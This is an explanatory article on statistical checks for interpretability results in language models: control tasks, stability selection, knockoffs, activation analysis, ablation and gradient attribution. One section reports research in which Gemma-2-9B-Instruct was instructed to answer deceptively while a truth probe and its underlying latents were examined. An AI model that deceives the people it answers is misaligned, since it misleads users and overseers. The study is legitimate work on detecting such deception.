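| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large neural network was much better at memorising random ones, although even the linear probe learned most of them. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first but 5.4 points more selective, so the first layer may have scored higher because word identity is easier to read from it.

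A control task measures a probe's ability to memorise, not the error rate of the selected features, and its interpretation is disputed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through a prompt. The method reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which made it look less selective than competing methods, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random labels. If the activations identify each word clearly, the random tags are easy to learn, so low selectivity may reflect the activations as well as the probe.

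A sparse probe that uses three features can memorise little, but choosing those three from thousands gives it extra flexibility. The control should therefore repeat the selection as well as the fit.

The random labels also need to follow whatever structure the probe might exploit, which isn't always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, so they had learned something beyond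 position. Their AUC was higher by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model.

### Stability selection

Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced stability selection in 2010 to find features that do not depend on a particular sample:

1. Draw a random half of the examples.
2. Select features from that half, for instance with an L1 penalty.
3. Repeat many times, and keep the features that appear in at least a share $\pi$ of the selections.

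If each half yields $q$ features on average out of $p$ candidates, the expected number of false selections is at most

$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

for any $\pi$ above one half. With 16,384 neurons, 50 selections per half and $\pi = 0.8$, the bound is about 0.25.

The bound assumes that the selection method does better than random guessing and that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected. Correlated activations break the second assumption. If an irrelevant neuron correlates with several relevant ones, a probe with an L1 penalty can select it in nearly every half of the data, so it passes the stability test. Correlation can also cause the test to miss useful neurons. If two useful neurons are nearly identical and each appears in about half the selections, both miss the 80% threshold.

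Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used a similar procedure to find coordinates that distinguish AI-written from human text. They concatenated one token's activations from all 12 layers of BERT, which gave 9,216 coordinates. For each of six text generators, they fitted 15 L1 probes on different training subsets and kept the coordinates that at least 12 probes had selected.

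Between 45 and 62 coordinates passed. In a typical pair of fits, 67% to 76% of the coordinates selected by either fit were selected by both, compared with less than 1% for random sets. Probes using only the stable coordinates were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, while probes using all the coordinates were 90.5% to 98.8% accurate.

These figures probably overstate the stability. Blicharz and Grunwald chose the penalty and sample size partly to maximise agreement between fits. Any two of their training subsets also shared at least about three-quarters of their examples, whereas two random halves of a dataset share only about half. Any artefact of the dataset would also recur in every fit.

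### Knockoffs

Knockoffs, developed by Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès, compare each feature with a synthetic decoy. In the version for features whose joint distribution is known, the procedure is:

1. Create a copy of every feature without using the labels. Exchanging any features with their copies must leave the joint distribution unchanged.
2. Fit one L1 probe to all the originals and copies.
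3. For each feature, compute $W_j = |w_j| - |\tilde{w}_j|$, the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight.
4. Find the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q,$$

and keep the features with $W_j \ge t$.

An irrelevant feature is interchangeable with its copy, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of $W_j$ values below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have values above $t$. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are irrelevant, at or below $q$.

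"Irrelevant" here means that a feature adds no information about the label once all the other features are known, so a noisy duplicate of a useful feature counts as irrelevant. Comparing a neuron with its copy guards against correlated neurons that stability selection would wrongly keep, because the copy has the same correlations and the L1 penalty wrongly selects it just as often.

Knockoffs suit long lists of features better than short ones. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a false discovery rate of 0.1 requires at least ten selections, so the method cannot return a three-neuron probe at this setting.

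In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to SAE latents from Pythia 70M, using 4,096 movie-review excerpts labeled positive or negative. He kept the 512 of 32,768 latents with the highest average activation and selected 129 of them at a target rate of 0.1. By the rule above, at most 11 latents had $W_j$ at or below the negative threshold.

The guarantee holds only if the copies have the right distribution, but Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were Gaussian. SAE latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, and Gaussian copies don't reproduce either property. The originals and copies are therefore not interchangeable, so the true error rate is unknown.

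Strong correlations between latents also weaken the test. In Enkhbayar's construction, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix limits how much every copy can differ from its original. If all the latents have variance 1 and just two of them have a correlation of 0.99, every latent's correlation with its own copy must be at least 0.98. The probe can then barely distinguish the originals from their copies, so real features may fail to pass.

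Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents carry no relevant signal. The method doesn't support this conclusion, because it limits only false selections and may miss latents that do carry relevant signal. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data.

### What the features respond to

Once chance is an unlikely explanation, the researcher needs to work out what the features represent. Researchers usually read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, but this can be badly misleading. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in Pythia 70M that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". Across ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those examples would conclude that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

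Twenty tokens out of ten billion show only the extreme end of the neuron's behaviour. Texts sampled from every level of activation are more representative. Another check is to average the neuron's activation for each token in the vocabulary. This is how Gurnee and colleagues discovered that their athlete neurons respond to sports in general.

A neuron's output weights can also be multiplied by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores, to show which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that are active on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lowercase ones, as expected before a new sentence. The lowercase tokens whose scores rose most included "amazon" and "wordpress", so the neurons probably also help to complete web addresses after a full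 stop.

Precision and recall help show whether a feature is broader or narrower than the label. In Pythia 6.9B, a probe for passive verbs found a neuron that was broader than its label, with high recall and low precision. It was active on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. A probe for verbs in general found one that was narrower, with high precision and low recall. It responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passives and several other types.

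Neither neuron matches a category in a grammar book at any threshold. The polysemantic neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word compounds also had higher recall than precision, but their false positives were unrelated phrases. It is therefore essential to read the false positives as well as measure precision and recall.

### Superposition, union and composition

If one neuron detects a concept poorly but three together detect it well, the network may represent the concept in one of several ways. In *superposition*, each neuron responds to the concept and to many unrelated things. In a *union*, each neuron detects one type of example, such as one kind of athlete. In a *composition*, each neuron detects one necessary property, such as being alive or being female.

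The three "social security" neurons in Pythia 1B illustrate superposition. To see why their sum detects the phrase, suppose that each neuron has a value of 1 on "social security" and 2 on its other triggers, and that no two neurons share another trigger. Each neuron alone is more active on its other triggers than on "social security". But the sum of the three is 3 on "social security" and at most 2 on anything else, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the phrase from everything else. The real neurons follow the same pattern.

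Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one can end at a given token. If several triggers could occur at the same position, their activations could add up to a false match.

The athlete neurons form a union. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for baseball, basketball, ice hockey and two kinds of football, and typically only one of the five was active for each athlete. In superposition, all of the neurons are active on each positive example, so checking which neurons are active together distinguishes it from a union.

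This check does not distinguish superposition from composition, because the neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer player" would also all be active on every positive example. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at what else activates each neuron.

| | Superposition | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons active on a positive example | All | Usually one | All |
| Recall of each neuron | High | Low | High |
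| What else activates each neuron | Unrelated things | Little, or closely related things | Other examples of one property |

The table describes ideal cases, and a real network may mix them or spread a concept over several layers. The network's weights can provide independent evidence. In an idealised model of superposition, neurons have large input weights and strongly negative biases, and the biases suppress partial matches. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the early layers of Pythia, where they also found the compound neurons. They acknowledge that it might have another explanation.

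### Ablating single neurons

A neuron with a clear meaning may still play no part in the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. When Gurnee and colleagues zeroed one French neuron, the loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70M model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model, which has over 40 times as many neurons. Loss on text in other languages hardly changed, which suggests the damage was specific to French. These figures are averages over whole passages, so the effect on particular tokens could be larger.

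Gurnee and colleagues used a few examples to prompt the models to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive. Ablating individual neurons that encoded these facts had very little effect.

They suggest that an earlier part of the network may have already computed the fact, so that the neuron merely responds to it, or that other neurons may do the same job. For example, suppose that a later layer computes $\min(1,\ a+b)$, and that neurons $a$ and $b$ are both 1 whenever the concept is present. Setting both to zero reduces the result to 0, but setting only one to zero leaves it at 1, so ablating one neuron at a time would not reveal that the network uses them.

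Much of the information in the selected coordinates can also be present in the others. In the BERT study, Blicharz and Grunwald replaced all the selected coordinates (53 to 92 of them) with their averages. A dense probe's accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators and by 1.06 points for the other. They also copied the selected values from AI-written texts into the activations of human-written ones. This changed 1% to 8% of the dense probe's predictions, 10 to 16 times as many as copying random coordinates did.

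Both tests measured how editing the recorded activations affected another probe. Blicharz and Grunwald did not run the rest of BERT on the edited activations. The experiment shows that information about AI authorship is spread over many coordinates, but it can't show whether BERT uses any of them.

### When an ablation is misleading

A large effect can be an artefact of the ablation. A neuron may never output zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can give later layers an input unlike any in training. Replacing the value with its average usually disrupts the network less, and copying the value from another real text disrupts it even less.

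SAE latents that jointly reconstruct a massive activation can also look misleadingly important, because ablating one upsets the balance between them. In four models, Delisle and Tan reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing each important latent by removing only the part perpendicular to the massive activation's direction.

To help rule out such explanations, the researcher should ablate equally many random features, measure the effect on unrelated text, and check that the output still makes sense. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) has a particularly clean control. It studied 1,000 Sudoku positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit, and ablated the neurons associated with one of the cells. The probability of that cell's digit fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell's digit barely changed. General damage to the network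 would have affected both.

### Why a decodable concept may be unused

A network may compute a concept for some other task, or the selected feature may only occur alongside the one that affects the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores based on recorded activations and outputs generally cannot determine what an intervention will do. Suppose, for example, that features $a$ and $b$ are always equal. The network's output might be $a$, $b$ or their average, and all three would produce identical records. But adding 1 to $a$ alone would raise the output by 1, 0 or 0.5, respectively.

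The gradient of the output does distinguish these cases, because it measures how the network would respond to a small change in each feature. For an edit $\Delta(h)$ to the activation $h$, the predicted effect on an output $F$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\right].$$

Calculating it takes one backward pass through the network for each prompt.

Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear probe, using SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Their probes predicted the model's output, the log-probability of the answer, instead of a human label. Among latents whose ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe probably did worse than chance partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change when a latent was active only on earlier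 tokens.

The probe's prediction can be wrong for three reasons. First, the fitted slope can differ from the average gradient when the network's response is curved and the activations are not Gaussian, because Stein's identity can then fail. Second, the feature may be correlated with others that the intervention does not change. Third, an ablation changes activations more on some inputs than on others, and the network may be unusually sensitive on those inputs.

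A latent can rank high on a statistical test but have little effect on the model's output when ablated. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the latent that a statistical importance test ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, so it isn't typical. But sets of latents chosen by gradient also had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights.

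### Ablating the features behind a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features behind a successful probe also control a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied an existing dense probe for truth. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents twice, by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

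They also learned a sparse set of latents by giving each latent a weight between 0 and 1 and using an L1 penalty to find a few that could reproduce the probe's score. Unlike the ranking by direction, this method accounted for how active each latent was. The table shows how often ablating each set reversed the model's answer.

| Latents ablated | Answers reversed |
|---|---|
| 54 high in both rankings | 26.9% |
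| 16 high in both rankings | 13.0% |
| 16 from the sparse set | 17.6% |
| 16 closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Random latents | 1.0% |

The sparse set is the closest of these to the result of a sparse probe, and it had nearly three times the effect of the latents that best matched the probe's direction. Good sparse selection can therefore find features that influence the output, even without gradients. But most answers stayed the same, so the 16 latents only partly determined them.

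Latents high in both rankings had a smaller advantage in a stricter test, in which Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents using half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating latents high in both rankings reversed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for latents high only in the probe's ranking. Ablating random latents again reversed 1.0%.

In a sample of 800 statements, ablating 16 latents that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The model still gave a valid answer every time, so the ablation did not simply break it. The ablation also did not make the model more honest. The latents seem to push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true.

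Single neurons can also have large effects in current models. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that promotes the names of state capitals and tested it on questions whose answers were capitals such as Austin. In most examples, they could make the model answer with the state instead by changing the neuron's strength. However, they chose this neuron for its estimated contribution to the output, not with a sparse probe.

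### Diagnosing a doubtful result

The table lists common problems with selected features and suggests what to try next.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High score in training, chance on held-out data | Lucky irrelevant features | Collect more examples and repeat the whole selection with shuffled labels |
| High held-out score, but a control task scores nearly as well | Memorised words, or clues from position or source | Hold out whole words, documents or sources |
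| Different features in each resample | Duplicates, or many weak features | Group correlated features and compare with random sets of the same size |
| High recall, low precision | A broader concept, or a polysemantic neuron | Sort the false positives by type |
| High precision, low recall | A narrower concept, or a specific latent that replaces the general one | Examine the missed positives |
| Poor at $k=1$, good at $k=3$ | Superposition, union or composition | Check which features are active together and what else activates each |
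| Top examples fit the description, but typical activations do not | A polysemantic neuron | Sample every activation level and average by token |
| Good probe, but ablation has no effect | Redundancy, or a concept the network doesn't use here | Ablate groups of features and check gradients |
| Ablation changes a probe's score but not the output | Features that the probe uses and the network does not | Select features by their effect on the output |
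| Ablation also harms unrelated text | An unnatural replacement value, broken cancellation or a polysemantic neuron | Substitute values from real texts and compare with random features |
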